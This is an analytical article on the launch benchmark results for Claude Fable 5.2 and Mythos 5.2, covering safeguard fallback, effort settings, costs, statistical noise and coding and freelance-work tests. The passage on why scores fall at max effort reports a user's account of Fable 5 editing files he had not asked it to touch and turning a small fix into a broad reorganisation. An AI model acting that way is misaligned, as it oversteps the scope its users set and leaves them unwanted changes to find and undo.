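# Launch benchmark results for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

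## The two models and the table Anthropic published

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two versions of one large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and use other programs as tools. The American AI company Anthropic released both on November 9, 2026, and published a comparison table (the launch table) and a system card the same day. The launch table compares the new models' results on fourteen tests with those of two earlier Anthropic models and one model each from OpenAI and Google. The system card reports the models' capability and safety tests and how Anthropic ran them. It is 264 pages long, according to the cloud engineer Aleinikov's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

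The new models came first on most of the fourteen tests. However, the scores in a single row are not always directly comparable, because they can come from different settings, different versions of a model and, in one case, different tasks.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, the filters that block requests for dangerous help. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it to the general public. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program to get access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a section-by-section reading of the system card, Mowshowitz also describes the safeguards as the only difference.

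When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, another model usually answers it, an arrangement called the fallback. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send requests that trip the cybersecurity safeguards to Opus 4.8 and those that trip the biology safeguards to Opus 5, both older and less capable models. A customer who asks Fable 5.2 about a software vulnerability may therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8. Developers whose own software calls Fable 5.2 have to set up the fallback themselves.

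Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives temporarily took earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market.

### Prices, and the rivals on launch day

Anthropic charges developers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the 5.1 versions, which cost $10 and $50. Anthropic says the new models generate text up to 30% faster than their predecessors. It also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the token price.

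Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Anthropic recommends starting with it for most everyday coding and knowledge work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists the same price on both models for cache reads, $0.20 per million tokens. This is the charge for reusing text that the service stored from an earlier step. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, with tools) rereads its own history repeatedly, so on long jobs Fable 5.2 costs less than twice as much as Opus 5.5, provided both models need about the same number of tokens.

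Models with higher token prices often don't cost more to use. Franzen reports from the system card that on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from the company Cognition, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at one of its middle settings. Opus 5.5 at its highest setting averaged $12.82 for nearly the same score. Fable 5.2 was therefore cheaper to use despite its more expensive tokens, at least on that test and at those settings.

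All four models in the comparison were recent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, just under ten weeks before the new release. OpenAI followed on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra, at the same token price as Fable 5.1, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) on the French site Le Recul. The November price cut therefore made Fable 20% cheaper than Astra, and Forlini (2026) led with that comparison in Fortune's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. The comparison holds for Astra's standard rates on shorter inputs.

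Opus 5.5 came out on September 22. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic already judged that it matched or exceeded Fable 5.1 on many evaluations.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the newest of the four and the hardest to get. Google announced it on October 28 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. On November 9 it was still in limited release, so most developers could not yet buy the Carbon model shown in the launch table. Those who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead.

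### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The most common score is the percentage of tasks that a model completes. A model is always tested in a harness, the software that gives it instructions, limits, and tools for actions such as editing a file or running a command. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. For this reason, the software company Vellum, which went through Anthropic's September table row by row, describes Fable 5's score of 24.7% on a test of scientific research as a result "on Anthropic's setup".

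Benchmarks also come in variants, and several rows of the launch table carry a qualifier such as "with tools", "relaxed score" or "offline set, partial". Scores on different variants of a benchmark can't be compared directly.

Claude models have effort settings, such as high, xhigh and max, that control how much they reason and work before finishing. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2's score rose from 45.3% at high to 49.1% at xhigh. At max it fell to 45.7%, while the average cost per task rose from $14.19 to $44.70, according to the figures in Aleinikov. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its effort setting, and so is a ranking of models that ran at different settings.

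Not every task has a right answer that a program can check. For a business memo or a financial analysis, graders can work from a rubric, a list of written requirements, and the rubric score is the share of those requirements that the work meets. Or they can put two models' work side by side and pick the better one. Many such comparisons together yield an Elo score, a rating system that comes from chess. Only differences between Elo scores carry meaning. On the conventional scale, if model A's rating exceeds model B's by d points, the probability that A wins a comparison is

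P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, the probability is one half. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any of these probabilities.

Fallback complicates scores as well, because a test can trip the safeguards just as a customer can. Suppose a share f of the tasks falls back to another model. The published score is then a blend:

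score = (1 − f) × a + f × b

where a is Fable's success rate on the tasks it keeps and b is the other model's success rate on the tasks it receives. If Fable solves 70% of what it keeps, the fallback model solves 40% of the rest, and 8% of tasks fall back, the blend comes to 67.6%. The 70 and the 40 are invented for the example, but the 8 is real. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, when it evaluated Fable 5. Most of those tasks were science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, dealt with the problem by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5, only one of which included the fallback answers. For the new model, the listing in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* carries the label "Max, Default Fallback",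 so a reader can see both the effort setting and the treatment of blocked tasks.

### The launch table

The figures below come from Anthropic's product page and are percentages, except in the Elo row. The second column shows Fable 5.2's score unless the cell names Mythos 5.2, and a dash means Anthropic gave no score. Unless a cell has a note, each model ran at the highest effort setting available, and the Claude models ran with their safeguards on.

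| Test | New model | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1 (xhigh) | 32.4 (xhigh) | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 (medium) |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6; Mythos 5.2: 75.3 | 52.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
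| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity; each lab used its own tasks) | Mythos 5.2: 76.3 | Mythos 5.1: 61.7 | 67.6 (no safeguards) | GPT-6 Cyber: 61 | — |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | Mythos 5.2: 89.6 | Mythos 5.1: 78.3 | 81.3 (no safeguards) | — | — |
| De novo binder design, 24 hours (protein design) | Mythos 5.2: 85.1 | Mythos 5.1: 79.1 | 82.6 (no safeguards) | — | — |
| WANDR, relaxed score (search) | 82.1 | 68.7 | 72.3 | — | — |
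| OSWorld 2.1, offline set, partial (computer use) | 89.3 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 64.9 | 27.6 | 39.4 | 29.8 | — |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, rubric score (knowledge work) | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo score (knowledge work) | 1785 | 1669 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | 41.3 (high) | 17.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 | — |
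| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (reasoning) | 74.2 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 57.2 | — |
| Chartography, no tools (reading charts) | 73.4 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

The table has fifteen score lines for fourteen tests because AA-Briefcase has both a rubric score and an Elo score. According to Franzen, either Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 leads on thirteen of the fifteen. Carbon leads on AutomationBench, and Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 15 points on the AA-Briefcase Elo score. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 52% of direct comparisons between the two.

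The new models do lead on thirteen of the fifteen rows, but the size of the lead varies widely. Fable 5.2 is 25.5 points ahead of the next model on RoboDojo Sim and 0.9 points ahead on Chartography. Three of the thirteen leads belong to Mythos 5.2 alone, in the cybersecurity and protein-design rows, where Anthropic published no score for Fable 5.2. Even Opus 5.5 ran without safeguards in those rows. Those scores are evidence of what the underlying model can do, but a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber will get. Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, has a score in twelve rows and beats every older or rival model in ten of them.

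Missing scores reduce the competition further. Carbon has no score on seven tests: CyScenarioBench, CVE Rediscovery, binder design, WANDR, RoboDojo Sim, the Remote Labor Index and Humanity's Last Exam. Astra has none on CVE Rediscovery, binder design or WANDR either, so on those three tests the new models beat only other Anthropic models. Both outside rivals have scores on only eight of the fifteen lines, and Fable 5.2 leads on six of those eight. Six of eight is still a strong result, and a fairer summary of how the new model compared with the competition than thirteen of fifteen.

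The size of the new models' gains depends heavily on which earlier Anthropic model is the baseline. Opus 5.5 had already passed Fable 5.1 on every line except the AA-Briefcase rubric, where it was 0.3 points behind. Across the fourteen lines reported as percentages, the new models' median gain is about 14 points over the 5.1 versions and 8.5 over Opus 5.5. These medians are only rough guides, because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another. But a good part of the apparent jump from Fable 5.1 had already arrived with Opus 5.5 in September, at half the token price.

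Effort settings differ most visibly in the first row, where Fable 5.2 ran at xhigh and Carbon at medium. Carbon's 41.1% may therefore understate what it can do, though more effort doesn't always help, since Fable scored lower at max than at xhigh. Fable's lead over Opus 5.5 in that row is 3.6 points at xhigh and would have been 0.2 at max. On the Remote Labor Index, the departure from the rule would have hurt Fable, if it had any effect, because Fable ran at high, below its top setting. It still scored nearly twice as much as any other model in the row.

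The launch table has no margins of error. Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for Terminal-Bench-Science in September. If the November scores are about as noisy, the 6.5-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra on that test is only a little more than one standard error of the difference (roughly 5 to 6.4 points, if the two errors are independent), so chance could easily produce it. The 22-point gain over Fable 5.1 is far larger than that standard error. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only 0.7 points, which is far too little to suggest that the safeguards lowered Fable's score on this test.

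### Who ran the tests

Most of these benchmarks come from outside Anthropic, but a benchmark's owner isn't necessarily the one who runs a model on it. In the launch-day blog post *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) states that Anthropic measured the results in all fourteen rows itself. Vonk offers no row-by-row evidence, and there are several reasons to doubt the claim.

Anthropic says in its footnotes that one test, RoboDojo Sim, "was run internally", which suggests that the company did not run all of the others internally. It does not say in the footnotes who ran the other thirteen tests, and it refers readers to the system card for its methods.

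The CyScenarioBench scores also suggest that Anthropic did not test OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber itself. According to Anthropic's footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks, but Anthropic could have given GPT-6 Cyber the same tasks as Mythos 5.2 if it had run the test. The 61% for GPT-6 Cyber is also the only percentage in the table without a decimal place, as one would expect if Anthropic had copied it from another source.

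Google had opened Carbon only to a limited group. Its FrontierCode score is from medium effort, although Anthropic's stated rule was to show the highest setting available. The simplest explanation is that somebody with access had run Carbon at medium effort and Anthropic used the result.

Anthropic also seems to have reused its own older results. Fable 5.1's November score on Terminal-Bench-Science, 52.6%, is the same as in the September table. With standard errors of about four points, a new run would probably have given a different score.

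The source of some scores remains unclear. RoboDojo Sim is the only test that Anthropic says it ran itself. For the rest, a mixture of its own runs and figures published by others is more likely than fourteen rows of Anthropic measurements. A mixture is reassuring in one respect, because rivals are unlikely to publish scores that understate their own models' performance, but it also means that two numbers in the same row may come from different harnesses. Leads of a few points over Astra or Carbon are therefore less secure than leads of the same size over Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, which Anthropic could test in the same way as the new model.

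## Coding benchmarks: FrontierSWE v2 and FrontierCode 2.0

Anthropic labels two of the fourteen tests in the launch table as coding tests. In FrontierSWE v2, an agent spends many hours on one large technical project and earns partial credit for its result. In FrontierCode 2.0, the agent changes an existing open-source program, and its work is graded by what the program's maintainers would accept. Fable 5.2 came first on both, leading Opus 5.5 by 7.6 points on FrontierSWE v2 and by 3.6 points on FrontierCode 2.0.

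### FrontierSWE v2

Proximal makes FrontierSWE, a software engineering (SWE) benchmark. *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, a post by Prime Intellect, which worked with Proximal on the release, describes version 1. Its tasks were long and open-ended, such as optimising a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) or training a model to make predictions about proteins. Agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of them.

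FrontierSWE v2 came out in September 2026. According to *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 34 tasks in five areas: implementation, performance engineering, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. One task is to rewrite git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig. Another is to decode speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity, and a third is to train a model that forecasts the weather.

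The agent has up to 20 hours for each task, and its result is scored from 0 to 100%, with partial credit. Every model attempts each of the 34 tasks five times. The headline score is the average across all attempts, so each task counts equally. Fable 5.2's 69.9% is therefore its average credit per task, not the share of projects it completed. A model could score about 70% by earning that much on every task, or by earning full marks on 24 and nothing on the other ten.

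The change in subject matter between the versions is harder to judge. Proximal Labs describe FrontierSWE in their code repository as a test of implementation, performance engineering and machine-learning research, so scientific computing and visual reasoning look like additions. But they may partly be new names for old categories, since the leaderboard data still has only three sub-scores, for implementation, performance and research. Either way, comparing the near-total failure on version 1 with the scores of 56% to 70% on version 2 does not measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

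The FrontierSWE leaderboard runs every model at its maximum effort setting in the same minimal harness, called proximus. If Anthropic took its figures from that leaderboard, the five scores are more comparable than those in most other rows. However, customers usually work with a fuller harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in which the same model may do better.

Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%, Opus 5.5 at 62.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2% and Fable 5.1 at 56.3%.

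### Whether the FrontierSWE lead is more than noise

The design of FrontierSWE v2 limits how large the error from repeated runs can be. Thirty-four tasks with five attempts each make 170 runs per model. Runs vary most if each one ends in either full marks or nothing, with the same chance of success on every task. In that extreme case, with an average near 70%, the standard deviation of a single run is about 46 points, and the standard error of the average is

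46 / √170 ≈ 3.5 points

Opus 5.5's standard error would be about 3.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 5.1 points. The 7.6-point lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

The true noise is almost certainly smaller, because runs earn partial credit and some tasks are reliably easier than others. If repeated runs of the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points, and the lead over Opus 5.5 is three and a half times that error. The 20-point figure is a guess, but it could be improved using each model's best and worst results from the five trials, which Proximal also publishes.

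More runs would not remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A gap of 7.6 points over 34 tasks is equivalent to full marks on 2.6 of them, so including a few different projects could have made the gap much smaller or much larger. If the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (another guess), the standard error is 25 / √34, or 4.3 points, and the lead is 1.8 standard errors.

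So Fable 5.2 is probably better than Opus 5.5 on these 34 projects, though this is somewhat less certain for similar projects in general. Its lead over Astra is only one and a half tasks and could easily be due to chance. Its 13.6-point gain over Fable 5.1 is much less likely to be due to chance, because it is 2.6 standard errors even in the extreme case where every run scores either zero or full marks.

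Proximal could shrink these errors with more tasks or more runs, but either would require much more agent time. Testing one model would already take 3,400 hours if every run took its full 20 hours.

### FrontierCode and the maintainers' standard

Many coding benchmarks pass a solution if tests show that the program behaves correctly. Professional programmers have to meet other standards too. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Maintainers often reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code, or changes unrelated files.

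Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark. The model also gets the project's general rules on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

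The maintainer writes a list of criteria for each task and sorts them into two groups. Blockers are the faults that would stop a merge, such as incorrect behaviour, poor performance or changes outside the scope of the task. Non-blockers cover matters such as style and readability, which a maintainer would like to see right but might let pass. Each criterion has a weight. With x = 1 for a criterion that the solution meets and x = 0 for one that it fails, the score for a run is

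score = 0, if the solution fails any blocker

score = Σ (weight × x) / Σ weight, otherwise

If the blockers make up 60% of the total weight, a solution that meets all of them and half of the rest by weight scores 80%. Missing one blocker reduces the score to zero, even if the solution meets everything else and that blocker has little weight.

Some checks are ordinary tests. To find out whether a model's own tests are useful, the graders run them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files a solution may change and how many lines it may add. Where several designs would be acceptable, a language model adapts the reference tests to the solution's names and structure, so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a function name. A language model also judges code quality against the maintainer's written instructions.

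Lu and colleagues give an example from a C++ project. The model had to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output on the screen was identical, but the solution would break if anyone later changed where the new function sends its text. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

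The zero rule and the short descriptions made the test hard. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

### What changed in version 2.0

Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) on October 27, 13 days before Fable 5.2. Lu and colleagues had made the first version difficult through stricter criteria instead of larger code changes. The new version uses both. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution touches 67% more files and changes 89% more lines, and the codebases are a quarter larger. Cognition also drew the tasks from 55% more repositories, wrote 43% more blocking criteria, and added security patches and performance improvements as task types.

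Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that aren't stated in the task but that a careful programmer would infer from the code. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the model has to fix both.

The maintainers' own published code often fell short as well. In 80% of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. During an automated audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's published solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

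Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version, but the stronger ones lost much less.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
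| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these eight models was less than 11 points on version 1.1 and is almost 28 points on version 2.0. A lead of a few points is therefore a smaller share of that gap than it used to be.

### The scores on FrontierCode 2.0

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Opus 5.5 45.5%, Astra 42.8%, Carbon 41.1% and Fable 5.1 32.4%. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by 16.7 points, but on Opus 5.5 by only 3.6. It leads Gemini 4 Argon, the more widely available Gemini model, by nearly 23 points.

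Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.5 and Astra are identical to those Cognition published in October, so they almost certainly come from there. Cognition runs a model five times at every available effort setting and reports the setting with the best average. If Carbon's score also came from Cognition, its "medium effort" label means that Carbon did best at medium and would not have scored higher with more effort. The same practice would explain why Anthropic lists both Fable models at xhigh in this row, when its general rule was to show the highest setting.

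Choosing the best of several settings raises every model's score a little, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be a lucky one. The noise is probably considerable, since the zero rule pushes many runs towards one extreme and the standard deviation of a single run could be close to 50 points. The two task sets in version 1.1 had 100 and 150 tasks. If version 2.0 is of similar size, five runs per task give a standard error of up to about 2 points for each model and up to 3 for the difference between two models. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is only slightly larger than that, and is less secure than its lead on FrontierSWE v2. The lead is more credible because Fable 5.2 is ahead on both tests, which have different makers, tasks and marking methods.

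The harness, the program through which a model works, is another source of doubt. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several harnesses for that version, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's own Devin. If Cognition kept this practice, a comparison between Fable and Astra is partly a comparison between their harnesses. Buyers may prefer this, since they also use models inside a harness, but it makes a lead of a few points hard to attribute to the model alone.

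Fable 5.2's safeguards may have lowered its score. The new version includes security patches, and some of these could have tripped the cybersecurity filter and triggered fallback. The effect was probably small unless security patches make up a large share of the tasks.

Cognition has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks because it sells Devin, a coding agent built on models like the ones it tests. It introduces FrontierCode 2.0 by saying that such coding work "remains far from solved", and a difficult benchmark suits a company that makes models more useful to programmers. But this gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI or Google. SWE-2, which its name suggests is one of Cognition's own models, fell from third among the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

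A bigger limitation is that outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Cognition keeps them private for a good reason, to stop developers from training models on the answers, but readers have to take its word for the quality of the marking. Lu and colleagues describe the benchmark's 81% advantage in one place as a lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than in SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than in leading benchmarks generally. The second claim is considerably stronger.

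Privacy doesn't fully prevent cheating either, because the projects are public and the published fix for a problem may be online. In version 1.1, Cognition gave a zero to any run where the model looked up a source containing the solution. The rewritten reference solutions in version 2.0 should also help, since a copy of the published fix will often fail a criterion.

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 also involves a good deal of programming, although Anthropic classes it as scientific research. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is much larger there, at 15.9 points. Astra and Carbon also beat Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, but both trail it on FrontierCode 2.0. Judging by these tests, the case for paying for Fable instead of Opus is stronger for scientific computing than for routine changes to an existing program.

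### Effort, cost and score

FrontierCode 2.0 also has the most detailed cost figures. Cognition defines cost as average spending per run at the developer's list prices, including any discounts open to everyone. Franzen and Aleinikov report the scores and costs below from the system card. The last column divides cost by score to give the average cost of earning the equivalent of full marks on one task.

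| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost per full task's worth of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | 45.3% | $6.72 | $14.83 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 49.1% | $14.19 | $28.90 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 45.7% | $44.70 | $97.81 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 45.5% | $12.82 | $28.18 |

Going from high to xhigh adds 3.8 points and $7.47 per task. Over 100 tasks, a team would pay $747 more and gain 3.8 tasks' worth of marks, at about $197 each. That is worth the extra money if a developer needs several hours to find and repair a bad change, but high is the better choice if a reviewer can reject the change in a minute and run the model again.

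Going from xhigh to max adds $30.51 per task and lowers the score by 3.4 points. Going from high to max adds $37.98 per task and raises the score by 0.4 points, or about $95 a point, but a 0.4-point difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Fable 5.2 on the high setting cost 48% less per task than Opus 5.5 on max for practically the same score, so it must have used far fewer tokens, probably between about a quarter and a half as many. The lower figure would be right if all of the cost came from tokens that are twice as expensive on Fable, and the higher figure if it all came from cache reads, which cost the same on both models.

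Opus 5.5 at max is hard to justify for this kind of work. Fable 5.2 at high does about as well for half the money, and Fable at xhigh scores 3.6 points higher for $1.37 more per task. That is 38 cents per extra point, about a fifth of what each point costs when moving from Fable at high to xhigh.

Opus 5.5 looks expensive here partly because max is its most expensive setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic recommends running Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks. He summarizes the company's advice for harder tasks as saying that anyone tempted by max should probably switch to a bigger model. The FrontierCode figures fit that advice well. Mowshowitz still runs Opus 5.5 at max for editing prose, where he finds it better than Fable. He expects most users to notice little difference between the two models on everyday tasks.

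Franzen suggests Fable for jobs where repeated attempts already waste time and money, such as moving an unfamiliar codebase to a new system. He also points out that developers can have a cheaper model consult Fable only when it gets stuck, so they pay Fable's prices for a small part of the job. The FrontierCode figures are for single models and don't measure how well this arrangement works.

### Why the score falls at max

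Fable 5.2 scored lower at max than at xhigh, even though it thought for longer and used roughly three times as many tokens at the same token prices.

The best available explanation comes from a user of an older model. In *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, Jozefiak (2026) describes running Fable 5 at max effort on its first day. The model rewrote files he had not asked it to touch, added needless layers of abstraction and turned a two-line fix into a general reorganisation of the code. He says the effort setting controls how much the model thinks at each step, not how many steps it can take. Most steps in a real job are simple, and a model that thinks for a long time about a simple step finds things to change.

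FrontierCode would penalize this behaviour. A solution that strays outside the scope of its task can fail a blocker, and it then scores zero even if the program works. The same extra changes might not lower the score on a test that only checked whether the code ran. The fall at max would therefore be partly due to FrontierCode's rules, though these resemble the rules of real projects.

Jozefiak's account is one person's experience with a model two versions older, and it doesn't come from FrontierCode runs. Still, some evidence points to a problem specific to the Fable models. Opus 5.5's published score comes from max, which under Cognition's rule means max was its best setting, so more thinking doesn't lower FrontierCode scores in general. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5.2, appears in the launch table at xhigh, so Fable 5.2 is apparently not the first Fable model to peak below its top setting. Cognition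 could test the explanation directly by counting how many solutions failed on scope at each setting.

Some of the 3.4-point drop from xhigh to max may be due to chance, since the standard error for a difference is up to 3 points. The drop is therefore weak evidence that max is worse than xhigh. The evidence that max is poor value is much stronger, because it cost three times as much and showed no gain.

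Aleinikov recommends that developers start at high when choosing an effort setting, and warns that the FrontierCode result is specific to one kind of task. The warning is reasonable, because Fable 5.2 still came first on FrontierSWE v2, where every model on the leaderboard runs at maximum effort. A project that takes most of a day probably has more steps where longer thinking helps, and an unnecessary change to a file does not reduce its score to zero.

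## Agent benchmarks of office and freelance work

On the office and freelance work benchmarks, Fable 5.2 had one of its largest leads in the launch table, on the Remote Labor Index, and its only two losses, on AutomationBench and the AA-Briefcase Elo score.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how many real freelance projects an AI agent can complete to a standard that a paying client would accept. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Each project has a finished version by a paid professional. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with that version, and the agent succeeds if they judge its work at least as good. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds, according to a description by the benchmark's makers quoted by Human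 Progress.

The launch table lists scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later.

All the published scores are multiples of 1/240, allowing for rounding, so the test almost certainly has 240 projects. The last column below converts each score to a number of projects on that assumption.

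| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the standard error of the difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about 4 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point lead. The order of the next three models is much less certain, since only eight projects separate them.

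A difference in harness is a more serious possibility. The Center for AI Safety tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with stronger agent software than it had used before, so some of the rise from 4.17% may have come from the harness. Anthropic doesn't state in its footnotes which harness each model used for the November figures, or who judged the work. Scores also jumped abruptly, from between 17.9% and 21.3% for three September models to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, seven weeks after the last of them. If Fable 5.2 had a better harness than the others, part of that gain came from the harness. Fable 5.2 ran below its top effort setting, so extra effort doesn't explain the jump.

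Mowshowitz thinks the RLI result shows that Fable 5.2 can do important tasks that were previously impossible for AI. He is probably right, but the totals don't prove it, because Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.5 could in principle have completed 144 different projects, including all 99 that Fable 5.2 completed. In practice, those three models surely completed many of the same projects. A list of the projects that only Fable 5.2 completed would show whether he is right.

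Fable 5.2 failed on the other 141 projects, and Anthropic's product page doesn't break down these failures. The automation rate doesn't show how bad they were, because a nearly perfect building plan and an empty file both count as zero. A client would have to check every deliverable to find the acceptable ones. A 41.3% success rate on separate projects also doesn't mean the model can replace an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models, none of which met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

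### AutomationBench

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on routine office work that spans several business programs. The agent works in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. It has to find the right commands itself and send them through each program's API, the interface that lets other software control the program, rather than click through screens.

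Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, which it describes in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It uses 657 private tasks from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent attempts each task once, with at most 50 turns. A turn is one round of output from the model, usually with a command to a tool.

Each task has objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The score for a task is

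score = 0, if the agent breaks any guardrail

score = objectives achieved / total objectives, otherwise

Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record, open a support ticket, notify the account manager and send the customer a reply. If it does everything except notify the manager, it scores 75%. If it also sends the reply to a second customer, which a guardrail forbids, it scores zero. A program checks the final state of the simulated apps, so no judge has to assess the quality of the work.

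In the launch table's "AutomationBench" row, Carbon scores 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scores 51.4%, and Opus 5.5 comes third. Anthropic's label omits the "-AA" suffix, so these figures may come from Zapier's own leaderboard and follow slightly different rules.

If the scores are based on about as many tasks as the Artificial Analysis version, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most 2.8 points. Carbon's 2.5-point lead could then easily be due to chance, but Fable 5.2's 8.9-point lead over Opus 5.5 and its 20-point gain over Fable 5.1 are unlikely to be. The two leaders are practically tied and well ahead of the rest, but they earn only about half of the available marks on work that a competent office assistant would find ordinary.

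### How AA-Briefcase works

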